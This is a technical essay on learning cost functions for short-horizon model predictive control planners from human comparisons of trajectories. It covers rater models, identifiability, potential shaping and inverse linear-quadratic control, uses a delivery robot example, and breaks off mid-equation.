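# Learning cost functions for short-horizon planners from human comparisons of trajectories

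## Short-horizon planners and how their costs are learned from comparisons

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. A computer predicts where different sequences of actions would take the machine in the next few seconds, picks the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out its first action, and then plans again from the new state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used such planners for decades, and many mobile robots now use them too. Their behaviour depends on the cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), with lower numbers being better. Engineers usually write this function by hand and adjust it until the machine behaves as they want. They can also learn it by showing people pairs of trajectories, asking which one they prefer, and fitting the function to many such answers.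 A cost function learned this way may not capture what people want, and even if it does, a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead may not act well on it.

### Planning two seconds at a time

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. Its state x is its position, heading and speed. Its action u is a command to the wheels. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action. If one step lasts a tenth of a second and the planning horizon N is 20 steps, the robot plans two seconds ahead. The stage cost ℓ(x, u) is the charge for each step: more for passing close to a person, for jerky movement, for crawling along. The terminal cost m is a single charge on the last planned state and stands in for everything after the planning horizon. The distance left to the delivery address is a crude but serviceable choice. At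 every step the planner minimises

ℓ(x_0, u_0) + ℓ(x_1, u_1) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + m(x_N)

over the N actions, where x_0 is the robot's current state, the dynamics link each state to the next, and hard limits such as top speed apply throughout. The robot executes u_0 and nothing else. A tenth of a second later it measures its state and solves the problem again. Someone may have stepped out of a doorway in the meantime, and the new plan allows for that. The price is that the closed loop, the behaviour that results from all this replanning, need not match any single plan. Nineteen of every twenty planned actions never happen.

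The classical stage cost is quadratic. For steering a system to rest at a target, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one weight matrix penalises distance from the target, a second penalises control effort, and a third sets the terminal cost. Robot software tends to combine more varied cost terms. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, a planner in a widely used open-source navigation package, adds up plug-in cost terms that the developer switches on and weights individually.

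Engineers keep the planning horizon short partly because the computer has to finish before the next action is due. The Nav2 configuration guide mentions 1,000 candidate trajectories of 56 steps each, computed 30 times a second, or about 1.7 million predicted steps every second. In a simulated driving test in *Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020), the best controller planned 16 steps of 0.085 seconds, or 1.36 seconds in all. Its slowest calculation took 0.081 seconds, which left almost no time for a longer plan. The other reason is model error. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so a small systematic mistake about, say, wheel grip grows along the plan, and the far end of a long plan may be very inaccurate.

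A horizon can also be too short. In the simulations of *Neural Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2024), control got worse as the horizon shrank, and with fewer than 27 steps the controller could not stabilise the system. The minimum workable horizon depends on the terminal cost. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that the stage costs evaluate the trajectory only locally, and the terminal cost should ideally supply the global information. If m were exactly the cost-to-go, the lowest total cost achievable from a given state onward, a one-step horizon would be enough because m would already include every later consequence. However, nobody knows the exact cost-to-go for a robot in a busy building.

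Writing the stage cost by hand is hard because people do not know how they weigh one goal against another, such as how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra ten centimetres of clearance. Zhu and colleagues tuned two controllers using comparisons and also tried to write a scoring formula for each. They found a workable formula for a chemical reactor after several rounds of trial and error, but several attempts failed to produce one for a car overtaking a slower vehicle. The effect of the weights is also hard to predict, because they act on behaviour only through the replanning loop. Doubling the weight on clearance may change nothing in an empty corridor but bring the robot to a standstill in a crowded one.

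Inferring a cost instead of writing it is an old idea. Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) posed the inverse problem of optimal control: given a control law, find all the cost functions for which it is optimal. Kalman solved it for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) took up the same problem for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward (a cost with the sign reversed), and found that a large set of reward functions usually explains the same behaviour. Both papers start from examples of good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), started from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a neural network to the comparisons, and used it to train a policy (a fixed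 rule from observations to actions) without a planner. In a 2021 control conference paper, Zhu and colleagues used comparisons to tune MPC. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, by Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), fitted the planner's objective itself.

### From comparisons to a cost function

The recipe goes as follows. An engineer records the robot under several different controllers and puts together pairs of clips, each L steps long. For each pair a rater marks the better clip, and the engineer writes p = 1 if it was clip A and p = 0 if it was clip B. A cost function with adjustable parameters (the quadratic weights, or the weights of a neural network) assigns a cost to each clip, and a logistic formula turns the difference into a probability:

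P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost(A) − cost(B)))

If A and B have equal costs, the probability that the rater prefers A is 0.5. If A costs one unit less than B, the probability is 0.73, and if it costs three units less, 0.95. So the formula allows for raters who contradict themselves, mostly on pairs with nearly equal costs. Christiano and colleagues add a constant 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people also make mistakes on easy pairs.

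Fitting means choosing the parameters that minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

If the current parameters give A a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 when the rater chose A and about 3 when the rater chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the cost difference is p − P, so confident mistakes change the parameters much more than pairs the model already predicts well, which hardly change them. In practice, engineers add a small penalty on large parameters.

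Only the difference between two costs enters the formula, so the choice of pairs matters. El Hasnaouy and colleagues require both clips to start from the same state. Otherwise a rater may prefer a robot that is already at the right door to one that is handling a long corridor as well as possible, and the answer gives no information about how to handle the corridor. Christiano and colleagues did not require this because they did not assume that they could reset their simulations to an arbitrary state. Their clips generally start in different states, which they acknowledge makes the answers harder to interpret.

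The last step is to give the planner the fitted function. Krupa and colleagues assign each trajectory its own cost, so the planner can search for the trajectory with the lowest one. A general-purpose classifier would only pick the better of two trajectories, which would not give the planner a quantity to minimise. If the fit is right, a rater would find the chosen plan at least as good as any other the robot could carry out. However, the robot performs only the first action and discards the rest of the plan, so the fit does not establish whether the rater would also prefer the closed-loop behaviour. The fit also does not guarantee stability, and a robot with a learned cost might oscillate around its target unless the engineer takes separate steps to prevent it. Both of these Italian studies tested the method on judgments that a computer generated from a formula.

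### Two models of the rater

The usual choice for cost(A) is the clip's total stage cost. This summed-cost model, known in the literature as partial return, assumes that raters prefer the clip with the lower total.

summed cost(A) = ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_{L−1}, u_{L−1})

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where a clip begins and ends. They propose the regret model, in which raters prefer the clip whose actions depart less from optimal behaviour. Write V(x) for the cost-to-go from state x. The advantage of an action is how much worse it is than the best action available, with all later consequences counted, and regret is the sum of advantages over the clip:

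advantage(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + V(next state) − V(x)

regret(A) = advantage(x_0, u_0) + … + advantage(x_{L−1}, u_{L−1})

When chance affects the next state, the advantage uses the average of ℓ(x, u) + V(next state) over the possible outcomes, so a reckless action that happened to turn out well gets no credit. When nothing is left to chance, the intermediate terms cancel and

regret(A) = summed cost(A) + V(x_L) − V(x_0)

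A summed-cost rater and a regret rater can disagree strongly about the delivery robot. In clip A, it drives smoothly down a corridor that a cleaning cart blocks further on. In clip B, it brakes and turns into a side passage. Suppose the stage costs add up to 2 for A and 5 for B. The cost-to-go is 15 at the shared start, and at the end it is 20 for A, because the robot will have to turn round, and 10 for B. A summed-cost rater prefers A with probability 0.95. The regret of A is 2 + 20 − 15 = 7 and that of B is 5 + 10 − 15 = 0, so a regret rater prefers A with probability below 0.001.

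The regret model makes the strong assumption that raters can recognise good play on sight. Knox and colleagues concede that this assumption holds less well when raters lack expertise. Experiments are needed to show which model better fits real people. The two models agree in one special case, where the environment is deterministic, both clips start in the same state, and both run until the task is over.

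If the clips start from the same state, V(x_0) cancels in the comparison, and the remaining terms of regret are the stage costs plus the cost-to-go of the last state. An MPC objective with a terminal cost has the same form. An objective without a terminal cost can match a rater who compares clips by regret only if the fitted stage cost becomes the advantage, and then it no longer measures the cost of the step itself.

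A cost function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for the stated use. For Knox and colleagues, this means that an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons is enough to find a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study a planner's actions rather than comparisons and set a stricter standard, requiring that exactly one set of cost parameters reproduce the observed actions once the overall scale is fixed. They call a cost generalizable if it yields the right first action in a state outside the data, which can happen even when several costs fit. Multiplying the delivery robot's whole cost function by ten changes none of its plans, so that ambiguity is harmless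 for planning. A harmful ambiguity arises if every clip shows an empty corridor, because the comparisons then do not determine how much clearance the robot should give a child.

A model is misspecified when it rests on a wrong assumption about the rater, the horizon, the dynamics or the form of the cost. For example, an engineer might fit summed costs to the answers of a regret rater, or leave noise out of the cost when noise is what bothers the office staff. More data doesn't correct either error. The fit still converges to the cost function that best reproduces the answers under the wrong assumption, and the estimate may look very precise.

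### Clip, plan and task

Three lengths are easy to confuse. The planning horizon N is how far ahead the robot plans, 20 steps or two seconds in the example. The clip length L is how much a rater sees, perhaps 50 steps or five seconds. The task horizon T is how long the consequences that matter take to unfold. If the blocked corridor delays the robot by a minute, T is 600 steps, and both the clip and the plan are too short to include the delay. The three lengths don't always fall in this order, since with one-second clips L would be shorter than N.

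Published work combines the clip length L and the planning horizon N in different ways. In the first of their two tests, Krupa and colleagues compared trajectories of 10 steps, planned 10 steps ahead, and then ran the controller for 30 steps. In the driving test of Zhu and colleagues, the plan covered 1.36 seconds, while the first author, who did the judging, saw the whole 15-second run. A mismatch between L and N matters because a cost fitted to clips of one length then has to rank plans of another. That works if the same stage cost applies at every step and the terminal cost approximates the cost-to-go. It may not work if the terminal cost instead fitted some peculiarity of how the clips ended.

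Because N and T differ, learning can have two aims: recovering what the person values, and finding a cost that makes this particular planner behave well. Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, showed in a driving simulator that achieving the first does not guarantee the second. They took the true cost as known and searched for a substitute cost that, when the planner optimised it over N steps, gave the lowest true cost over all T steps of the closed loop. In one scenario, with N = 5 and T = 15, a car came up behind a slower one. Given the true cost, the planner stayed in its lane and slowed down, because five steps were enough to include the penalty for crossing the lane line but too few to include the benefit of driving faster afterwards. With the substitute cost it changed lanes, and the true cost of the run fell by 86%. A learned terminal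 cost, the standard remedy, reduced the true cost by 60% alone and by 80% when combined with a substitute cost.

The substitute did this by penalising the car for staying in the centre of its lane, although the true cost contained no lane preference. The better-performing cost was therefore a wrong description of what the passenger wants, and a planner with a longer horizon would have no use for it. Substitutes can also depend on the situations used in the search. For the lane change, one starting position was enough to find a cost that also helped from new positions, but when the car had to wait for an undecided driver ahead, Jain and colleagues needed more than five starting positions to beat the true cost consistently. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) formulates the same kind of search for controlling simulated bodies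 with many muscles.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two aims much earlier, for learning from demonstrations. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its behaviour still scores close to the expert's on that function. With comparisons, the aim depends largely on whether the engineer uses the answers to evaluate controller settings or trajectories. Zhu and colleagues evaluate controller settings. The rater prefers one complete run to another, and the algorithm learns which weights, step length and horizon produce runs that people like. The runs already include the effects of a short horizon, so this method serves the second aim directly, but it doesn't describe what makes a trajectory good. Krupa and colleagues evaluate trajectories. Their fitted cost does describe what makes a trajectory good,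 at least for trajectories like those in the data, but it can lead to the same problem as the true cost in the lane-change example.

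## Proofs about what comparisons reveal of a cost function

A learned cost is useful to a planner only if the raters' answers pin down the parts of it that affect planning. The easiest case to analyse is a cost that is linear in its weights. Suppose the delivery robot's stage cost is a weighted sum of k measured features, such as seconds of delay, units of jerk and time spent close to people. Let z(A) be the list of features added up over clip A, and w the list of weights. The summed cost of the clip is then w · z(A), each weight times its feature with the products added together, and the logistic formula depends only on

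cost(A) − cost(B) = w · (z(A) − z(B))

A comparison therefore constrains the weights only along the difference between the two clips' features. Suppose all the clips come from a brisk controller and a gentle one, and each second a clip saves adds two units of jerk. The answers then determine twice the jerk weight minus the delay weight, and nothing else about these two weights. A delay weight of 3 with a jerk weight of 1 predicts the same answers as 5 with 2, no matter how many pairs from these controllers are compared. But the two sets of weights can lead to different behavior. Suppose the robot can save a second by passing close to someone, with no extra jerk, and other pairs have shown that passing close adds 4 to the cost. The robot stays back if the delay weight is 3 and passes close if it is 5.

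The remedy is to use comparisons varied enough that their feature differences span all k directions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) states this usual condition. If it holds and raters follow the logistic formula, unlimited answers determine the weights exactly.

With limited data the guarantee has the same restriction. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the gap v between the fitted weights and the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

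average over the pairs of (v · (z(A) − z(B)))² ≤ C × (k + log(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. An error in a direction that no pair covers adds nothing to the left side, so the bound puts no limit on it. This is dangerous because a planner searches for whatever trajectory has the lowest fitted cost, and the one it finds may owe its low cost to an error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove a version of this for one-off choices. For any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which acting on the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average against the best choice. A pessimistic variant, which marks down options that the data cover thinly, has a loss that shrinks roughly as 1/√n if the data cover enough of the options. The equivalent for a planner would be a surcharge on plans unlike anything the raters saw.

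It is less clear how many comparisons an engineer needs. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fairly small number can be enough in principle for a linear reward. However, that argument relies on answers that give the degree of preference, and a yes-or-no answer is much weaker evidence. Engineers also don't usually know in advance whether the true cost is linear or which pairs to choose, so real datasets have to be considerably larger.

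To choose pairs of clips for a planner, El Hasnaouy and colleagues use a score that increases with uncertainty about the answer, distance from earlier pairs, and distance between the two clips. Results were generally poor when they left out the last term. This is because, under the logistic formula, two nearly identical clips always get a predicted probability close to 0.5, so the answer seems usefully uncertain. But their feature difference is almost zero, so the answer barely constrains the cost function.

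Raters may also be unable to choose, for example when one clip is faster and the other safer. Drago and colleagues let raters answer "incomparable" as well as "A", "B" or "equally good", and model the rater as holding several objectives at once. Given enough variety in the pairs, the answers still determine the sum of the objectives, which is all that a planner with a single cost needs. They do not fully determine the separate objectives. With two, the answers leave open which is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the answers equally well. Learning from answers that include "incomparable" also needs more varied pairs, with at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences for k features, or 55 for ten.

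### Scale, step charges and starting states

However varied the features are, comparisons can't determine the scale of the cost if raters always choose the clip with the lower total, because multiplying the whole cost by ten changes none of their answers. If raters' choices have logistic noise, the scale can be determined, because how often they pick one clip over the other depends on the difference between the two costs. An unknown scale is harmless until the engineer adds a hand-written term, such as one for battery use, which might outweigh the learned cost or have no effect.

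Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't identify a constant added to the cost of every step. If both clips have L steps, adding c to the stage cost adds cL to both totals and cancels out, whether or not the raters make mistakes. The constant doesn't affect a planner that sums N stage costs for every plan, since each plan's total rises by cN. It does matter when plans can end early. Suppose that delivering the parcel ends the task and no further costs are added. A cost of 1 per step then makes the robot hurry, while a cost of −1 per step, which fits the comparisons equally well, makes it stay out for ever. The engineer can remove this ambiguity by including some clips that continue after the task ends and fixing the cost of those idle steps at zero.

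When both clips start in the same state, as El Hasnaouy and colleagues require, any function of the start state also cancels. This is usually harmless, because all the plans the robot considers at a given moment start from its current state. But it matters if the engineer wants to compare different start states, for instance to decide which of two robots should take a job.

One-step clips are the exception, because every state in the data is then a start state and the comparisons only rank actions taken in the same state. Adding any function h(x) of the state to the stage cost leaves every answer unchanged. But a planner that looks two or more steps ahead chooses which states to visit, so h can change its choice. For example, one-step comparisons cannot show that the corridor past the meeting room is a bad place to be.

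### Identifying optimal behaviour

Knox and colleagues require only that unlimited comparisons be enough to identify the optimal policies, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the cost itself. A model of the rater meets this requirement if the optimal policies can be identified in every environment and for every clip length, given data that contain every possible pair of clips of that length.

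Under the regret model, comparisons of all clips identify the set of optimal policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal, so the clips that raters rank highest are the ones made up entirely of optimal actions. Since the data contain every clip, these top clips contain every optimal action in every state, which determines the set of optimal policies. The proof assumes only that raters prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, so it does not depend on the logistic formula.

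A rater who judges by regret already knows which actions are best and conveys that knowledge through the comparisons, which makes the theorem less surprising. The theorem concerns behaviour that is optimal over the whole task, but a robot that plans two seconds ahead may act differently under two costs that share the same optimal policies.

The summed-cost model fails the test in several ways. Knox and colleagues first consider raters who make no mistakes and a task that involves chance. The robot can take a safe option that costs 0, or a gamble that costs 10 half the time and gains 11 (a cost of −11) the other half. The gamble's average cost is −0.5, so the robot should take it. If the gain were 9, the average cost would be +0.5 and the robot should take the safe option. Yet a summed-cost rater gives the same ranking in both cases, with the lucky outcome first, the safe option second and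 the unlucky outcome last. A regret rater judges the decision rather than the luck, and so ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when the gain is 11 and below it when the gain is 9.

Logistic noise solves this problem in theory but hardly in practice. The rater would mistakenly prefer the safe option to the lucky outcome about 17 times in a million if the gain is 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is 9. Telling these two gains apart would take tens of thousands of answers about a single pair.

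Random outcomes can also mislead engineers who compare whole controllers by majority vote without fitting a cost. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example that includes a gamble with a 1 in 5 chance of a reward of 5 and no reward otherwise. Raters who always prefer the higher total can favour the worse policy in most comparisons, because majority votes reflect how often a policy wins but not by how much. The same can happen with logistic raters if the two policies are close enough in value.

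### A task one step longer than the clip

Knox and colleagues' other counterexample involves no chance and bears directly on clip length. In the delivery robot version, the robot is at a junction. It can end the job at once by leaving the parcel at reception, which costs 10, or take two ordinary steps to the correct office. If an ordinary step costs 4, carrying on costs 8 and is the better choice. If an ordinary step costs 6, carrying on costs 12, so the robot should leave the parcel at reception.

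If the clips are one step long, a summed-cost rater who makes no mistakes is indifferent between any two ordinary steps and prefers each of them to leaving the parcel at reception, whether an ordinary step costs 4 or 6. Complete data on one-step clips therefore fit both costs, although the two costs lead to opposite decisions at the junction.

Two-step clips would settle this case, because a rater could then compare the whole walk, at 8 or 12, with the stop at reception, at 10. But for any clip length L, the same problem arises when the walk takes L + 1 ordinary steps. Let the stop at reception cost F. Suppose the true cost per step is less than F/(L + 1), so that carrying on is right, but the learned cost lies between F/(L + 1) and F/L. Under the learned cost, the whole walk costs more than F, so stopping at reception wrongly appears better. Yet any L ordinary steps still cost less than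 F, so the ranking of clips is the same under both costs. With F = 10 and L = 2, this happens when the true step cost is 3 and the learned step cost is 4.

Raters' mistakes also help somewhat here. A logistic rater would prefer the stop at reception to an ordinary step 0.25% of the time if the step costs 4, and 1.8% of the time if it costs 6. But one-step clips cannot distinguish costs of 4 for a step and 10 for reception from costs of 7 and 13, because the gap is 6 in both cases. With the higher costs, the walk costs 14 and reception costs 13, so the best decision flips. This is again the effect of a constant charge per step, the second failure that Knox and colleagues prove, which arises in tasks that can take different numbers of steps. They report that it did serious damage in their experiments.

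Their third failure concerns the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Many learning methods multiply a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so distant costs count for less. Changing γ can change which policy is optimal. A one-step clip has no later steps to discount, so γ doesn't affect its summed cost, and answers based on that sum can't be used to infer γ. A regret rater's answers do depend on γ, because the cost-to-go depends on it.

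### Shaping and the planner that stops early

Another ambiguity is harmless to a planner that looks all the way to the end of the task, but not to one that stops early. Take any function φ of the state and define a new stage cost

ℓ′(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + φ(next state) − φ(x)

This is potential shaping. When the robot adds up the new costs over a clip, each state in the middle contributes φ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

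summed cost′(A) = summed cost(A) + φ(x_L) − φ(x_0)

If two clips share their start and their end, φ changes both totals by the same amount, so the raters' answers stay the same. Completed deliveries from one depot to one address meet this condition, so no number of comparisons between them can reveal φ. Varying the address from pair to pair doesn't help if the two clips in each pair still go to the same address.

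The same sum shows what shaping does to a planner. All plans start from the robot's current state, so −φ(x_0) is the same for every plan and has no effect on the choice. What the planner minimises is, in effect,

ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + m(x_N) + φ(x_N)

Shaping the stage cost is therefore equivalent to adding φ to the terminal cost. If every plan runs to the delivery address, φ(x_N) is the same for all of them and the robot's choice does not change. If plans stop after two seconds, they end in different places and φ can change which one the robot chooses. Comparisons of completed trajectories thus give no information about how good it is to end up in one place rather than another, which is the information a short-horizon planner most needs.

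A two-step example shows how much this can matter. Route A costs 1 and then 1. Route B costs 0 and then 5. Let φ be the cost-to-go, which is 2 at the start, 1 after A's first step, 5 after B's first step and 0 at the goal. The shaped costs are:

- Route A: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- Route B: 0 + 5 − 2 = 3, then 5 + 0 − 5 = 0

| | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of route A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
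| Steps of route B | 0, 5 | 3, 0 |
| Probability that a rater who sees full routes prefers A | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Choice of a two-step planner | A | A |
| Choice of a one-step planner | B | A |

Route B costs 3 more than route A under either cost function, so comparisons of full routes cannot distinguish the two functions. A one-step planner without a terminal cost considers only the first step. Under the original cost, that step costs 0 on B and 1 on A, so the planner takes B, for a total cost of 5. Under the shaped cost, it takes A, for a total cost of 2.

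The cost-to-go is the ideal choice of φ, and other choices can make a short-horizon planner choose the wrong route. If φ were 10 after A's first step instead of 1, the full-route comparisons would be the same, but A's first step would cost 9 and the one-step planner would take B.

The fitting procedure determines which of these costs the engineer gets. Suppose each of the four steps has its own parameter and the engineer adds a tiny penalty on the squares of these parameters. The fit then spreads the difference evenly, with −0.75 for each step of A and 0.75 for each step of B. The one-step planner takes A as a result of the penalty, since the raters' answers are equally compatible with costs that send the robot down B.

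### Advantage in the place of the stage cost

Because φ in the example is the cost-to-go, the shaped cost there is the advantage from the regret model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that a planner can safely use this advantage as a stage cost. The best action in every state then costs zero and all others cost more, so the lowest possible total from any state is zero. Later steps can't make up for a bad first one, so a one-step planner that takes the lowest-cost action is optimal and needs no terminal cost.

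On every pair of clips, a regret rater with stage cost ℓ gives the same answers as a summed-cost rater whose stage cost is the advantage, so researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of rater from comparisons alone. To find out which model describes people better, they need raters whose costs they know in advance, as in Knox and colleagues' experiment with human raters.

When raters judge by regret, fitting a model that wrongly assumes they judge by summed costs may be safer for a short-horizon planner than fitting the correct model. The stage cost fitted under the wrong assumption approximates the advantage, which already includes later consequences. Fitting the regret model determines the optimal policies but leaves the stage cost open to shaping by any φ, because shaping does not change the advantage. A planner that minimises this stage cost over a few steps can go wrong unless it also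 uses the matching cost-to-go as its terminal cost.

The approximation's weak point is the constant cost per step, because comparisons of equally long clips do not show that the best action should cost zero. This does not affect a one-step planner, since adding a constant to every action's cost does not change which action costs least. But a planner with a long horizon may rush to finish the task if the fitted cost of the best action is slightly above zero, or avoid finishing if it is slightly below. To reduce this problem, Knox and colleagues let clips continue past the end of the task in 30 small grid worlds, with judgments computed from regret. This moved the fitted cost of the best action closer to zero, but not all the way.

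### Data that would close the gaps

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. They treat data as good enough for an intended use if the remaining ambiguity is harmless, meaning that any two reward functions that would produce the same data always lead to the same result in that use.

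Comparisons reveal the most when a logistic rater compares trajectory segments of every possible length, including single steps against an empty segment. Unlimited answers of this kind determine the cost of every transition that can occur, leaving no scale, constant or φ undetermined. If raters compare only whole trajectories from the usual starting states, φ remains undetermined, except that it must have the same value in all those states. The proof uses infinite trajectories, where discounting shrinks the contribution of φ at distant states to zero, so φ remains undetermined even when the two trajectories in a pair do not lead to the same state.

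Raters who never make mistakes reveal less about the cost function than raters who sometimes do, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how large a difference in cost is, while perfectly consistent answers indicate only its direction. Error-free comparisons of stretches never determine the scale of the cost function. In some environments, they are also consistent with any distortion of the step costs that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that inferring size from mistakes relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real raters may make mistakes because they are tired or distracted, and the frequency of such mistakes is a poor measure of cost.

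Asking raters about gambles avoids this problem. A rater might choose between a certain delay of 10 seconds and an even chance of no delay or a 25-second delay. Answers about gambles over whole trajectories determine the cost up to scale and φ, even if the raters are perfectly consistent.

Logistic comparisons of either trajectory segments or whole trajectories are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, because shaping does not change what is optimal over the whole task. Skalse and colleagues do not analyse planners that stop before the task ends, and they leave limits on clip length to future work. Both conditions are normal for a robot that learns from short clips, so the sufficiency result does not carry over to it.

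The derivations for short planners lead to the following list.

| What the comparisons leave open | When it can change a planner's choice | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in feature directions that no pair covers | When plans differ in those directions | Pairs whose feature differences span all directions |
| Overall scale | When the engineer adds another cost term | Repeated answers from raters whose noise is known |
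| Relative size of costs, if raters make no mistakes | When outcomes involve chance, or the task is longer than the clips | Choices between gambles, or clips as long as the task |
| Constant charge per step | When plans can end at different times | Clips of different lengths, or clips that run on past the end of the task |
| Charge for being in a state, with one-step clips and shared starts | When the planner looks two or more steps ahead | Longer clips that pass through different states |
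| Shaping function φ | When plans stop before the task ends | Clips that start together and end in different states |
| Discount factor | When costs fall at different times | Clips longer than one step |

The remedy for φ works as intended only with summed-cost raters. If raters look beyond the end of the clip, they judge the end state by what is likely to follow, and the fitted stage cost absorbs that judgment. Even with summed-cost raters, determining φ doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In the two-route example, raters who compare only the first steps by summed cost prefer B's first step with probability 0.73. Their answers rule out the shaped cost in favour of the original one, and the one-step planner then takes the higher-cost route. An engineer who knows the original cost still has to work out the cost-to-go and add it as a terminal cost.

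Whether φ is worth determining depends on the purpose. Any φ that improves deliveries is welcome if deliveries are all that matter, but it is a problem if the building's managers want to know how much the staff mind a robot in the corridor. The inferred preferences then have to be right, as Skalse and Abate stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

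Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, if each resolves something the other does not. In a single environment, though, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, and they expect data from several environments to help more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that actions observed in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

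If the stage cost depends only on the current state and action, changing the dynamics can help comparisons distinguish the true cost from shaped versions of it. When the delivery robot carries heavy parcels, the same wheel command leads to a different next state. A cost that was a shaped version of the true one for the empty robot is then generally no longer a shaped version for the loaded robot, and comparisons of completed deliveries can reveal the difference. For the same reason, when a cost learned in simulation is used on a real robot, a φ that was harmless under the simulated dynamics can change the robot's behaviour under the real ones, even if the robot plans to the end of the task.

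## Proofs about what a planner's actions reveal of its objective

An engineer who wants a cost function for the delivery robot may not need raters. If another robot already drives well, or a person steers this one by remote control, the engineer can record states and actions and look for a cost function that makes those actions optimal. This is inverse optimal control. It needs no model of how raters judge, but it assumes that whoever is steering minimises some cost. Most of the proofs concern linear dynamics and quadratic costs:

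next state = A x + B u

stage cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x lists n state coordinates, measured from a target, and u lists m inputs (from here on, m is the number of inputs, not the terminal cost). A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the inputs change it. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. The optimal action is a matrix, called the gain, multiplied by the state. In Kalman's inverse problem, the observer knows the whole control law, whereas a recording of a replanning robot gives the observer less information.

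### The part of the plan nobody sees

Suppose first that the robot computes one plan and follows it to the end. Its gain changes during the plan, because a late correction has little time to reduce the cost. Without a terminal cost, the last action is zero, because the objective penalizes effort but not the state that action leads to.

Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) prove in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that the gains of a single plan determine Q uniquely if the observer knows all the gains, knows R, and knows that there is no terminal cost. The plan must cover at least n + 2 points in time, and the inputs must be able to steer every state coordinate eventually. If two versions of Q gave the same gains, their costs-to-go could differ only in ways that the inputs cannot influence within one step. The proof works backwards from the end of the plan, where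 both costs-to-go are zero. One step earlier, they differ by exactly the difference between the two Qs. Each further step back rules out another direction in which the Qs might differ, until none is left and the two must be equal.

A robot that replans at every step always plans N steps ahead, so it applies the same first-step gain every time and never applies the later gains it computes. Each recorded action therefore comes from a different plan.

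### Counting the unknowns

Jin and colleagues analyse this kind of recording for an observer who knows A, B and N. Their cost can also include linear terms in the state and the input, which move the point the robot steers towards. The first action of each plan is then an affine function of the state, meaning a matrix times the state plus a constant:

u = M x + b

Every observation depends on the cost only through the same M and b. M has mn entries and b has m, so a recording of any length contains at most m(n + 1) independent numbers about the cost. K observations also contain at most Km numbers. A cost with p unknown parameters is therefore identifiable only if p ≤ Km and p ≤ m(n + 1). If there are no linear terms, b is zero and the second limit is mn.

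For a robot with six state coordinates and two motor commands, Q has 21 separate entries and R has three. The overall scale does not affect the actions, so there are 23 unknowns, which exceeds the limit of 12. If the engineer assumes that Q and R are diagonal, so that each coordinate and each command has its own weight and there are no cross terms, seven unknowns remain. Determining them takes at least four observations.

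| Cost for six states and two inputs | Unknown parameters | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full quadratic | 23 | 12 |
| Diagonal quadratic | 7 | 12 |
| Full quadratic with all linear terms | 31 | 14 |
| Diagonal quadratic with all linear terms | 15 | 14 |
| Diagonal quadratic with linear terms in the state only | 13 | 14 |

The count can rule a cost out, but a cost that passes may still not be identifiable. Take a cart on a rail with position s and speed v. Its next position is s + v and its next speed is v + u. As in the analysis of Jin and colleagues, each step is charged for the state it leads to:

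a × (next position)² + c × (next speed)² + u²

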